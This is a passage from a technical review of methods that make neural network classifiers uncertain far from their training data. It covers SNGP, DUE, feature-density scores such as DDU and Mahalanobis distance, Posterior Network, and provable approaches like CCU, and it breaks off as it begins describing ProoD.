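The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed during training. Liu and colleagues use D = 1,024.

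The inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) is an average of products of two cosines, and a trigonometric identity splits each product into the cosine of a difference and the cosine of a sum. The random offsets b make the cosines of the sums average to zero. The cosines of the differences average to exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2) because the rows of W are Gaussian. The inner product therefore approximates the radial kernel with length scale 1 and variance σ². With 1,024 cosines and σ² = 1, the typical error for two distant inputs is about 1/√1024, or 0.03.

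In SNGP, each logit is a weighted sum φ(x)·β, and training changes only β and the hidden layers. As in an ordinary network, training minimizes the classification loss plus a penalty on the length of β, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior on these weights.

In the final pass through the training data, SNGP also adds up a precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance of β. For two classes and a standard normal prior it is

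P = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ) φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for one of the classes on training example i. This is a Laplace approximation: it treats the distribution of β as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a width set by the curvature of the loss there. With more than two classes, Liu and colleagues's original version has a separate matrix for each class. Strictly, the hidden layers should stay frozen while the matrix accumulates, but Liu and colleagues found that leaving them free made no significant difference.

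For a new input, SNGP then computes

mean logit m = φ(x)·β

variance v = φ(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ φ(x)

The input passes through the hidden layers only once. The variance takes about D² multiplications, roughly a million for 1,024 features.

Because of the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), examples that the model classifies confidently hardly reduce the variance. The factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, but 0.0099 at 0.99 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. Suppose 5,000 training images, as many as CIFAR-10 has in each class, have the same features, and σ² = 1. The variance at those features is 0.02 if the model gives each image a probability of 0.99 and 0.67 if it gives each 0.9999, compared with about 1 far from all data. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly may therefore show only a modest difference in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

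### How much of the fall comes from the variance?

To turn the mean and variance into probabilities, SNGP divides the logits by a factor that grows with the variance:

p = softmax(m / √(1 + (π/8)v))

This approximates the average of the class probabilities over the Gaussian distribution of the logits. Liu and colleagues also tried sampling logits from the Gaussian and averaging their softmax outputs, which performed about equally well.

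The table applies the adjustment to two classes, where m is the difference between their logits and v its variance.

| Mean m | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 10 | v = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A large variance can lower the confidence from 0.98 to 0.65 while the mean logit stays at 4. But a radial kernel limits the variance to σ², however far the input is from the data. With σ² = 1, the variance alone lowers the confidence only to 0.97, so most of the fall must come from the mean, which returns to zero far from the data.

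Unlike the GP layer, the Gaussian last layer that Kristiadi and colleagues analysed on ordinary ReLU features produces a logit whose mean and spread both keep growing with distance.

A larger σ² gives the variance more influence. Liu and colleagues choose σ² by minimising the log loss on a small set of held-out images from the training distribution, and compare its effect to that of a temperature. They find that σ² has little influence on OOD detection, probably because multiplying all the variances by a constant does not change their ranking. Because the held-out images are all in-distribution, they provide no direct information about how unsure the model should be outside that distribution.

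### Changing the softmax instead

Averaging the softmax over Gaussian logits has no exact formula. Sampling works, but it takes more computation as the number of classes grows and must be repeated for every prediction. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) proposes changing the output function so that most of the calculation can be done with a formula.

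The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. One could approximate its average by averaging the numerator and the sum separately. For a Gaussian logit z with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(z) is exp(m + v/2). If every class has the same variance, the factor exp(v/2) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels, and the approximated confidence would not depend on the variance.

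Mucsányi and colleagues replace the exponential in the softmax with a function that levels off, either the sigmoid or the cumulative distribution function Φ of the normal distribution, and still divide by the total. For a Gaussian logit with mean m and variance v, the average of Φ is exactly Φ(m/√(1 + v)). The average of the sigmoid is approximately the sigmoid of m/√(1 + (π/8)v), the same adjustment that SNGP uses. With the sigmoid and mean logits of 4 and −4, the confidence is again 0.98 at a variance of 0 and 0.65 at a variance of 100.

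The remaining error comes from averaging the numerator and the total separately. It is zero if the total is constant, and Mucsányi and colleagues prove that it shrinks as the variance of the total shrinks. They also prove that the error from approximating the sigmoid does not grow with the number of classes. A further approximation gives a distribution over the class probabilities, from which one can calculate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty without sampling.

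The method has been applied to SNGP, to Laplace approximations of ordinary networks, and to classifiers in which the network itself outputs the variance of its logits. It converts means and variances into probabilities more accurately, but it cannot make those means and variances depend on distance from the training data. When a network outputs its own variance, nothing in particular makes that variance large far from the data.

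Dividing by the total also discards information about how low the scores are overall. Logits of −4 and −8 give sigmoids of 0.018 and 0.0003, which suggest that the input belongs to neither class. After the division, the first class has a probability of 0.98. DUQ does not divide its scores by their total, so its confidence would stay low when every score is low.

### Too few random features for too much data

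SNGP uses D random cosine features, so it has only D adjustable weights for each class, and those weights determine its output everywhere. Data from one region can therefore make its predictions confident in regions where it has no data, a problem that an exact GP does not have.

The smallest version of this has two features, cos(x) and sin(x). Suppose the task is regression, the noise variance is 1 and all the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. Before training, the variance is 1 at every input. After ten evenly spaced examples, the variance at x = 10 is 0.16, and after a thousand it is 0.002. The examples near zero determine both weights almost completely, so little uncertainty remains at any input. An exact GP with a radial kernel of length scale 1 would still have a variance of 1 at x = 10. Adding more random features delays the problem because there are more weights to determine, but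 with any finite number of features, enough data will still make the variance small far from the training inputs.

van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2021 paper with a one-dimensional regression problem whose training inputs leave a gap between −3 and 3. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's output layer gave a wide uncertainty interval in the gap. With a million points from the same distribution, the interval in the gap was as narrow as the one over the data. This is the wrong way for an error to go, because the practitioners with the most data would get the least warning.

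For classification the effect should build up more slowly, because the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) scales down each confident example's contribution to the precision matrix. A million training examples with a predicted probability of 0.999 add about as much to the matrix as a thousand regression examples with noise variance 1. The regression experiment shows that the flaw exists, but it would probably take more training examples to appear in a confident image classifier.

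The mean has a related problem because it is a finite sum of cosines, which do not fade with distance, so it never settles at zero. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and it appears as periodic ripples in their one-dimensional regression test. Their argument that the mean tends to zero and the variance to its maximum holds for the radial kernel itself, but only approximately for a finite set of cosines.

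From the formula for φ with σ² = 1, the ripples in the logit along a ray have a root mean square of ‖β‖/√D, where ‖β‖ is the length of the weight vector. Since φ(x) has a length of about 1, reaching a logit of 4 anywhere requires a weight vector of length about 4 or more. With D = 1,024 features, the ripples are then at least about 0.125, which is harmless because it gives a confidence of only 0.53. If fitting the data needs a weight vector of length 40, the ripples are about 1.25, and the confidence before the variance adjustment is around 0.78 at inputs arbitrarily far from the data.

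### DUE: inducing points instead of cosines

DUE keeps the radial kernel and instead approximates the training set with a small number of inducing points, which are artificial examples at learned positions in feature space. For each class, it also learns a Gaussian distribution over the GP's values at those points.

Let k be the list of kernel values between a new input's features and the inducing points, K the matrix of kernel values among the inducing points, and S the learned covariance of the GP's values there. The variance at the new input is

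σ² − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k

Far from all the inducing points, every entry of k is practically zero, so the variance is σ². The number of training examples affects only the learned quantities, such as S, and cannot lower the variance there. This is why DUE's uncertainty in the gap in the regression experiment was about the same with 1,000 training points as with a million. DUE will be too uncertain in a region that has training data but no inducing point nearby, which is usually a safer error than the one random features make.

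DUE's GPs also have constant prior means, learned separately for each class. Far from the data, the logits therefore return to these constants, which may not be zero. If the constants differ, the class probabilities there will usually not be uniform. In a one-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, a GP with inducing points predicted negative values where it had no data, while an exact GP returned to zero. They attribute this to the positions of the inducing points and acknowledge that more modern methods may avoid it. A learned constant mean would produce a similar pattern.

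DUE is more involved to train than SNGP. It adjusts the hidden layers, the inducing points and the Gaussian distributions together. Before training, it passes 1,000 training examples through the hidden layers, clusters their features, and uses the cluster centres as the initial inducing points. The initial length scale is the average distance between these features.

With n training examples and m inducing points, the computation grows as m²n instead of n³. Ten inducing points were enough on CIFAR-10. With 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 points, accuracy stayed between 95.3 and 95.6 per cent and log loss hardly changed, probably because the features form about one cluster per class. With ten classes and ten inducing points, DUE is similar to DUQ, which also measures distances to ten learned positions. But DUE adds a prior variance and produces class probabilities. It can also handle regression, which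 DUQ's yes-or-no loss does not allow.

To make a prediction, DUE draws 32 samples of the logits and averages their softmax outputs. This is fast because the pass through the hidden layers runs only once. A large number of classes is a bigger problem, because each class has its own GP and would need at least some inducing points near its examples. Liu and colleagues consider such methods too computationally demanding for ImageNet's thousand classes.

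### Prototypes without a distance constraint

Both GP layers rely on spectral normalisation, which requires skip connections. DDAR drops this requirement. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, add a layer of 64 or 256 trainable prototypes, which are vectors in feature space. The layer computes the cosine of the angle between an input's features z and each prototype pᵢ, and outputs

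exp(−cos(z, pᵢ))

DUQ's centroid layer takes these values as input. The training loss is DUQ's without the gradient penalty, plus two terms. The first is meant to keep the prototypes apart, and the second stops the network from relying on a single prototype. As printed, the first term has the wrong sign, because minimising the negative sum of the cosine similarities between prototypes would draw them together.

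DDAR was uncertain away from the data on the two crescents, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it avoids feature collapse. Their theoretical case is weak because it relies on a theorem that concerns only the largest factor by which a function can stretch distances. The theorem states that a function with a small Lipschitz constant gives values close to its average, and they infer that constraining this constant encourages collapse. However, shrinking all distances equally does no harm, because the kernel's length scale can compensate.

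The DDAR paper also calls its new layer distance-preserving because the layer's outputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between the features. This is only an upper bound, and a layer with a constant output also satisfies it. Even the upper bound fails for very short feature vectors. With the prototype (1, 0), the features (δ, 0) and (0, δ) give outputs of 0.37 and 1 however small δ is, although the distance between the features tends to zero as δ does.

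DDAR's main weakness for distance awareness is that a cosine ignores length, so multiplying the features by 1,000 leaves its output unchanged. As an input moves outward along a ray, DDAR's scores therefore settle at a level that may be high or low, as they do when an ordinary network rescales its features to a fixed length. DDAR can recognise an unfamiliar input by an unusual direction, but not by its distance alone. Zhang and colleagues also list the lack of a deeper theoretical understanding of feature collapse as a limitation.

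### Uncertainty from the length of the output

A more recent proposal measures no distance to any reference point. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, train a network to output a magnitude R and a direction vector d, whose product is the prediction. In classification the correct answer for the first of two classes is (1, 0) and for the second (0, 1), so d should always have length 1. Training encourages this length but does not enforce it, and the uncertainty score is

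u = R · |‖d‖ − 1|

An input halfway between the classes shows why the length is informative. The best compromise between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 0.71. With R = 1, its score is 0.29, whereas an input the network assigns firmly to one class has a score close to zero.

This makes the score mostly a measure of ambiguity. When Choi and colleagues tested it on the two crescents, scores were high near the decision boundary and low farther away, the same pattern as a softmax network's uncertainty. They improved OOD detection by also training on blends of images from different classes with blended labels, which teaches the network to produce shorter vectors.

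The score may still rise at extreme distances. The direction vector of a ReLU network usually grows in proportion to distance along a ray, so its length moves away from 1. The score then grows unless the magnitude R shrinks enough to compensate. In a regression test on the function x³, the uncertainty widened outside the training range. But an unfamiliar photograph with ordinary pixel values can produce a vector close to (1, 0) and a score near zero.

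Choi and colleagues prove that the prediction error is at least about as large as u, provided the error in R is comparatively small. A high score is therefore good evidence that the prediction is wrong, but a low score doesn't show that it is right, because the theorem gives no upper limit on the error.

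## Can the density of a network's features do the same job?

Another approach keeps the ordinary softmax output and separately estimates how densely training features surround those of a new input. Anyone with the training data can often do this for an existing network without retraining it.

### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, describe a simple method of this kind, DDU for short:

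1. Train a softmax classifier in the usual way, with residual connections and spectral normalisation to discourage feature collapse.
2. Pass the training set through the network once more. For each class c, compute the mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c of its features, and its share π_c of the examples.
3. For a new input with features z, add up the Gaussian densities of all the classes: q(z) = Σ π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c). A low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
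4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty. If it is low, disregard the softmax.

One can treat an input as OOD if its density is lower than that of 99 per cent of the training examples. Temperature scaling can still calibrate the softmax, since it does not affect the density.

The table applies DDU to the earlier example with two round clusters, using the coordinates themselves as features.

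| Input | Softmax confidence | Log density |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of class B (5, 0) | 0.993 | −2.5 |
| Empty midpoint (0, 0) | 0.5 | −14.3 |
| Remote point (15, 0) | 0.9999997 | −52.5 |
| Remote point (5, 100) | 0.993 | −5,002.5 |

The density ranks the four inputs by their distance from the nearest data, but the softmax confidence at the remote points is as high as before. DDU gives users the density to check before they rely on the softmax confidence, which does not fall with distance.

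### Why one number cannot serve both purposes

Mukhoti and colleagues use a dataset they call Dirty-MNIST to show why two numbers are needed. Half of it is ordinary handwritten digits. The other half is ambiguous digits with several plausible labels each, which they made by blending pairs of real digits in a generative network. Their OOD images are pictures of clothing.

Softmax entropy was low for clear digits and high for ambiguous ones, as it should be. For clothing it ranged from low to high, and many pictures of clothing had the same entropy as ambiguous digits. Entropy detected clothing with an AUROC of 0.83, while the same network's feature density reached 0.999. But density could not replace entropy for telling clear digits from ambiguous ones. Both kinds were in the training set, so their densities overlapped.

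The density's performance also depended on the features. In two networks without residual connections or spectral normalisation, its AUROC was only 0.71 and 0.89. Mukhoti and colleagues found that removing spectral normalisation from a residual network made little difference on photographs, and they suspect that the residual connections provide most of the benefit.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty lowers accuracy in active learning, where a model selects the examples that people label next. Mukhoti and colleagues let networks choose from 1,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Networks that chose by feature density reached 70 per cent accuracy after 240 labels. Those that chose by softmax entropy peaked at about 50 per cent, because that measure favours ambiguous digits, from which a network learns little.

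They also prove that softmax entropy must sometimes rank inputs wrongly if ensembles work as intended. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 for each of two inputs, but the mutual information is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, which marks the first as less familiar. Subtracting the mutual information from the entropy gives the members' average entropy, which is 0.19 for the first input and 0.59 for the second. At least one member must therefore be more certain about the first input, and a network trained on its own could just as well have been that member.

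Replacing the softmax with class probabilities computed from the Gaussians by Bayes' rule has two problems. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that the mixture with the best density may not give the best class probabilities. Bayes' rule also uses only the ratio of the class densities, so it ignores how small both are. In the two-cluster example, the log of that ratio is ten times the horizontal coordinate, so the odds for class B at (15, 0) are e¹⁵⁰ to 1, even though both densities are tiny there. These probabilities would be even more overconfident than the softmax's.

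### Mahalanobis distance

DDU refines an older score from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). That score also fits a Gaussian to each class but uses one covariance matrix Σ for all of them. The distance to class k is

M_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

and the smallest M_k over the classes measures how unfamiliar the input is. M_k is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of the data's own spread. Apart from a constant, −M_k/2 is the log density of class k.

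Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically.

| Features | Euclidean distance from the mean | M | Share of the class with a larger M |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 1.8 | 41% |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 0.03% |

The point (4, 0) is more unusual than (0, 2) by Euclidean distance. Under Mahalanobis distance, (4, 0) is unremarkable and (0, 2) is very unusual, because the class hardly varies along the second coordinate.

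The original method first nudged each input slightly towards its nearest class, then computed the score at every layer and combined the results with trained weights. Later work mostly uses only the final features.

A shared covariance matrix needs less data than one matrix per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a covariance matrix fitted to 500 vectors of 640 features has no inverse, so fitting each class separately needs a correction, such as a small constant added to the diagonal. Müller and Hein (2025) write in *Mahalanobis++* that nobody has yet made Gaussian mixtures work on ImageNet as an add-on to existing networks. With enough data, separate matrices can help a lot. For a CIFAR-10 network, Mukhoti and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.91 with separate matrices and 0.83 with a shared one when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100. When the OOD images were street numbers,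 the shared matrix did slightly better.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance gives every direction equal weight, including those that hold no useful information. If 640 features are Gaussian, the squared distance M of a familiar input is about 640, with a standard deviation of about 36. An unfamiliar input that lies five standard deviations from the mean in one direction, and is ordinary in all the others, has an M only about 25 higher, which is within the normal variation for familiar inputs.

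Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed this in a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 images. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked ordinary in the rest, which drowned out the difference. Their remedy is to subtract a background distance:

R_k(z) = M_k(z) − M₀(z)

where M₀ comes from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two terms nearly cancel. The AUROC rose from 0.750 to 0.811. Up to constants, the score is a log likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the background.

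This cancellation has a serious drawback for distance awareness. In the two-cluster example, the relative distance is −0.96 at the centre of class B, 25 at the midpoint and 91 at (15, 0), which ranks these points correctly by distance from the data. But at (5, 100), a hundred units above the centre of class B, it is −0.96 again. The classes do not differ vertically, so the subtraction cancels the vertical distance, and the score ignores it just as the softmax does.

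An earlier result seems to conflict with this remedy. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a distance that ignores class labels, the same one Ren and colleagues subtract, detects OOD images as well as the class-wise distance. Ren and colleagues point out that the earlier work dealt mainly with far-OOD images, which can be unusual in directions unrelated to the classes. A near-OOD image is unlikely to differ much in those directions, so including them mostly adds noise.

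### Normalised features and nearest neighbours

Müller and Hein found another weakness in the plain Mahalanobis distance. In many ImageNet models, the length of the feature vectors varies far more, within and between classes, than it would if the features followed Gaussians with a shared covariance. Longer vectors therefore get higher OOD scores, whether or not the image is familiar. Black or single-coloured images often produce short vectors, so the method mistakes them for familiar ones.

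Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance, and does the same to the feature vector of each new input. In a vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance failed on 14 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images without this normalisation and on none with it. On ordinary OOD photographs, normalisation improved detection in 41 of 44 models. At a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, it reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent.

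Discarding the length of a feature vector also discards some information about distance. In the two-cluster example, (5, 0) and (15, 0) both become (1, 0) and get identical scores. Mahalanobis++ detects unfamiliar photographs well, but it therefore cannot recognise an input whose features differ from familiar ones only in length.

The same limitation applies to *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which also scales features to length 1 but assumes no particular distribution. Its score is

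s(z) = ‖ẑ − ẑ₍ₖ₎‖, with ẑ = z/‖z‖

where ẑ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training vector. A class can then have any shape, including several separate clumps. Choosing k above 1 also makes the score less sensitive to stray examples. With k = 50, it would take 50 of them in one place to make a neighbourhood familiar. In exchange, the method has to store and search the features of the training set, whereas the Gaussian scores need only means and covariances.

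### Posterior Network

All these scores are separate from the class probabilities. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, instead use density to compute the probabilities themselves. An encoder network maps the input to a short feature vector z, and for each class c, a normalising flow estimates the density p(z | c). A normalising flow is a chain of invertible functions that reshapes a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to fit the data, and its density has an exact formula.

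The model turns each density into a number of imaginary observations by multiplying it by N_c, the number of training examples in the class:

α_c = 1 + N_c p(z | c)

The α's are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its average gives class c the probability α_c / Σα. The sum of the α's measures the amount of evidence, so a larger sum means lower epistemic uncertainty.

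The table shows this for two classes with 5,000 examples each.

| Input | Densities for A and B | α for A and B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 0.01 and 0.0001 | 51 and 1.5 | 0.97 |
| Familiar and ambiguous | 0.01 and 0.01 | 51 and 51 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.000001 and 0.00000001 | 1.005 and 1.00005 | 0.501 |

In the last row, class A's density is still a hundred times class B's, and Bayes' rule would give class A a probability of 0.99. The 1 added to each α prevents this because it outweighs the evidence when both densities are tiny. The ambiguous input gets nearly the same class probabilities as the unfamiliar one, but its α's add up to 102 instead of 2.

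Each density must integrate to 1, so the evidence for a class is limited to N_c in total. High density around the training features therefore leaves little density for the rest of the space. This holds for a fixed encoder, but the limit does not prevent feature collapse.

Here too, magnified inputs are easier to detect than inputs that are only unfamiliar. Charpentier and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 model's evidence to separate street-number images from CIFAR-10 images. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which like AUROC is 1 for perfect separation. It was 0.78 for normal street-number images and 0.99 when their pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Hofman and colleagues found Posterior Network among the worst methods at detecting even far-OOD images.

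### Density-Softmax

Bui and Liu (2023), in *Density-Softmax*, keep the standard output layer and multiply its logits by the density of the features:

pₖ = exp(q(z) zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(q(z) zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, and q(z) is the density rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This amounts to temperature scaling with a different temperature for every input, so the predicted class never changes. If two logits differ by 8, the confidence is 0.9997 at q(z) = 1, 0.69 at 0.1 and 0.52 at 0.01.

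Bui and Liu first train the classifier with a gradient penalty like DUQ's. They then freeze the hidden layers and fit a single normalising flow to all the features. Finally, they retrain the output layer with the density included, so that the layer can adjust to the smaller logits.

They prove that the prediction becomes uniform as the features move infinitely far from the training features, because the density goes to zero. This also requires the density to fall faster than the logits grow. Gaussian tails meet this condition, but a density that fell only in proportion to 1/distance would leave a constant logit difference.

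They also claim that the density always falls as the average distance to the training features rises. This fails at the empty midpoint between the two clusters, as the similar claim about the GP did.

The rescaling can easily go wrong when there are many features. In a 640-dimensional Gaussian, the density at a typical example is only about e⁻³²⁰ times the density at the peak, so dividing by the peak density would reduce the logits of nearly all training examples to zero. Bui and Liu warn that the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on the density model, which can be hard to fit well.

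### Does high density mean that an input is familiar?

The best-known evidence against using density this way comes from models of raw images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several types of density model on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. The same happened with other pairs of datasets.

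A Gaussian example shows how this can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose images have 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A second set of images has the same mean but half the standard deviation. Under the first set's distribution, the second set's log density is higher by 1,152 on average, although such uniform images would practically never occur in the first set. Density is highest at the centre, but in so many dimensions hardly any of the data lie there.

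Charpentier and colleagues answer that their model avoids the problem by using few features, chosen for the classification task, and a separate density for each class. This helps, but the problem can return when there are more features. A familiar image with 640 Gaussian features has an M of about 640, while a feature vector of all zeros has an M equal to the class mean's squared distance from the origin, which may well be less. The short feature vectors that Müller and Hein found passing as familiar are an example, and unfamiliar images often have short feature vectors. Normalising the vectors' length removes this particular failure.

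Le Lan and Dinh raised a more basic objection in 2021, which is that density depends on how one chooses to describe the data. If an invertible function turns z into t, the densities are related by

p(t) = p(z) / |det(∂t/∂z)|

The determinant measures how much the function stretches volume around z, and it can vary with z. For example, let z be a single standard normal feature and t = Φ(z), the share of the distribution below z. Then t has a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so extreme values of z map to points that are as dense as those for ordinary values, although t holds the same information as z. Other functions would give the extreme values the highest density.

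Measuring density in feature space is less arbitrary than measuring it in pixel space, since training has shaped the features around the classes. But the choice is still partly arbitrary, because networks with the same predictions can have different features. Limiting how much the network can stretch distances helps less than one might hope. In 640 dimensions, ten residual blocks with α = 0.1 distort distances only mildly, yet they can shift the log densities of two inputs relative to each other by about 1,280.

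The methods differ in how sensitive they are to a change of feature coordinates. Multiplying all features by an invertible matrix leaves the Mahalanobis distance unchanged and changes every Gaussian density by the same factor, so DDU still ranks inputs in the same order, though some non-linear changes could change the ranking. Posterior Network depends even on the units, because it compares densities with the fixed number 1. If z has six coordinates, doubling them all divides every density by 64, and the familiar, clear input in the table would then get a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.97. Charpentier and colleagues fix the scale by applying batch normalisation after the encoder, and they report that this stabilises training.

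The objection does not apply to a ratio of two exact densities, because the determinant appears in both and cancels. This favours likelihood ratios such as the one behind the relative Mahalanobis distance. However, which inputs count as unfamiliar then depends on the background density chosen. With the background that Ren and colleagues use, (5, 100) counts as no more unfamiliar than the centre of class B.

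## Which designs come with a proof of low confidence far away?

DDU and similar scores flag unfamiliar inputs but leave the softmax as confident as before. Other designs change the classifier so that its confidence is provably low far from the training data. An earlier training method lowers confidence in practice but has no comparable guarantee.

### Training on noise images

After proving that ReLU networks become certain far from their data, Hein and colleagues tried to lower that confidence by training on noise. The simpler of their two methods, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), minimises

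loss = average of −log p_y(x) over training images + λ · average of maxₖ log pₖ(z) over noise images

where y is the correct class of the training image x. The second term is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on the noise image z. With λ = 1, half of every batch is noise. Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half had random pixel values. Hein and colleagues then blurred all of them and stretched their contrast to the full range.

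A network trained this way may still assign high confidence to images that differ slightly from the noise it has seen. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) therefore replaces the log confidence at z with the highest log confidence among images whose pixel values all lie within 0.3 of those of z. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so ACET approximates it in 40 small steps. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises confidence, then limits each pixel's total change to 0.3.

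The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the altered noise, the search took 200 steps instead of 40.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Street numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

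Both methods barely changed accuracy. Their effect on noise also appeared on images of street numbers, which neither network had seen in training, but not on the near-OOD photographs of CIFAR-100.

Networks trained with ACET are still ReLU networks, so their confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. Hein and colleagues measured how much a noise image must be magnified before a network is 99.9 per cent confident. ACET raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. They also clipped the magnified images' pixel values to the permitted range. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was then more than 95 per cent confident on 99.9 per cent of the images, and the ACET network on 3.4 per cent. For networks trained on street numbers, ACET only reduced this share from 99.9 to 50.2 per cent.

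A search that finds no confident image doesn't prove that none exists. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, trained ACET on random noise and then searched neighbourhoods of a different shape around noise images. In 64.5 per cent of these neighbourhoods for CIFAR-10, and 96.5 per cent for CIFAR-100, they found an image on which the network was more confident than on the median familiar image.

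### CCU: Gaussian mixtures for familiar and unfamiliar images

Meinke and Hein's own design, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), combines a classifier with two density models:

pₖ(x) = (qₖ(x) · f_in(x) + λ · f_out(x)/K) / (f_in(x) + λ · f_out(x))

Here qₖ(x) is the probability that an ordinary softmax classifier assigns to class k, and K is the number of classes. The densities f_in and f_out describe familiar and unfamiliar images, and λ, which Meinke and Hein set to 1, is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs. The result is a weighted average of the classifier's probabilities and a uniform distribution, so the predicted class is the same as the softmax classifier's.

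Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians over pixel values, with distances scaled by the covariance of the training images. Meinke and Hein fitted f_out on the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. They trained the classifier and both densities together.

The proof requires every Gaussian in f_out to be wider than every Gaussian in f_in. The narrower Gaussians then fade faster far from all the centres, so f_in becomes negligible compared with f_out and the prediction approaches the uniform distribution. If the Gaussians in f_in were wider, the confidence would instead approach the classifier's own. Training enforces the condition by keeping the Gaussians in f_out at least twice as wide as those in f_in.

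Under this condition, the theorem gives an explicit distance from the nearest training example beyond which no class has a probability above (1 + ε)/K. The theorem holds for any classifier q, even one that is certain everywhere. For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, there are two classes, q is always certain, and the inside and outside densities are Gaussians centred at zero with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The confidence of the combined model is then 0.83 at the centre, 0.65 at a distance of 2, 0.53 at 3 and 0.5001 at 5.

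With many dimensions, the change becomes abrupt. If the same two Gaussians cover 3,072 pixel values, familiar images lie about 55 units from the centre, and the two densities are equal at about 75 units. As the distance increases by a fifth of a unit around that point, the weight on the classifier falls from over 99 per cent to under 1 per cent. In this example, CCU leaves q's confidence almost unchanged for any unfamiliar photograph closer to the centre than that.

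CCU can also bound the confidence over a whole ball of inputs, meaning all those within a distance R of some point x₀. No input in the ball can be closer to an inside centre than x₀ is by more than R, which gives an upper bound on f_in. Likewise, none can be farther from an outside centre by more than R, which gives a lower bound on f_out. If b is the ratio of the first bound to the second, then everywhere in the ball

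confidence ≤ (1/K) · (1 + Kb/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

With ten classes and λ = 1, a ratio of 0.011 keeps the confidence below 0.11.

For each dataset, Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and computed the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence stays within 10 per cent of its minimum, 1/K. None of the balls contained a training or test image. They then searched each ball for an image on which a CIFAR-10 model was more confident than on the median familiar image. They found one in every ball for an ordinary network, an ensemble and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. They found none for CCU, but they had chosen the balls to fit its guarantee, so no other result was possible. They also found none for an ACET network trained on the Tiny Images and tested on CIFAR-10, though that network comes without a proof.

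CCU's error rate was 5.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 25.9 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6 and 23.3 per cent for an ordinary network. CCU also gave 5.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 0.11. The theorem limits confidence on inputs far from the training data, but it doesn't prevent the model from giving low confidence to images like those it was trained on.

### ProoD: a second network that can be checked

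Gaussian mixtures over pixels are too crude to describe photographs well. ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, propose, replaces them with a small neural network, the discriminator. It estimates the probability s(x) that an input is familiar, and the combined model is

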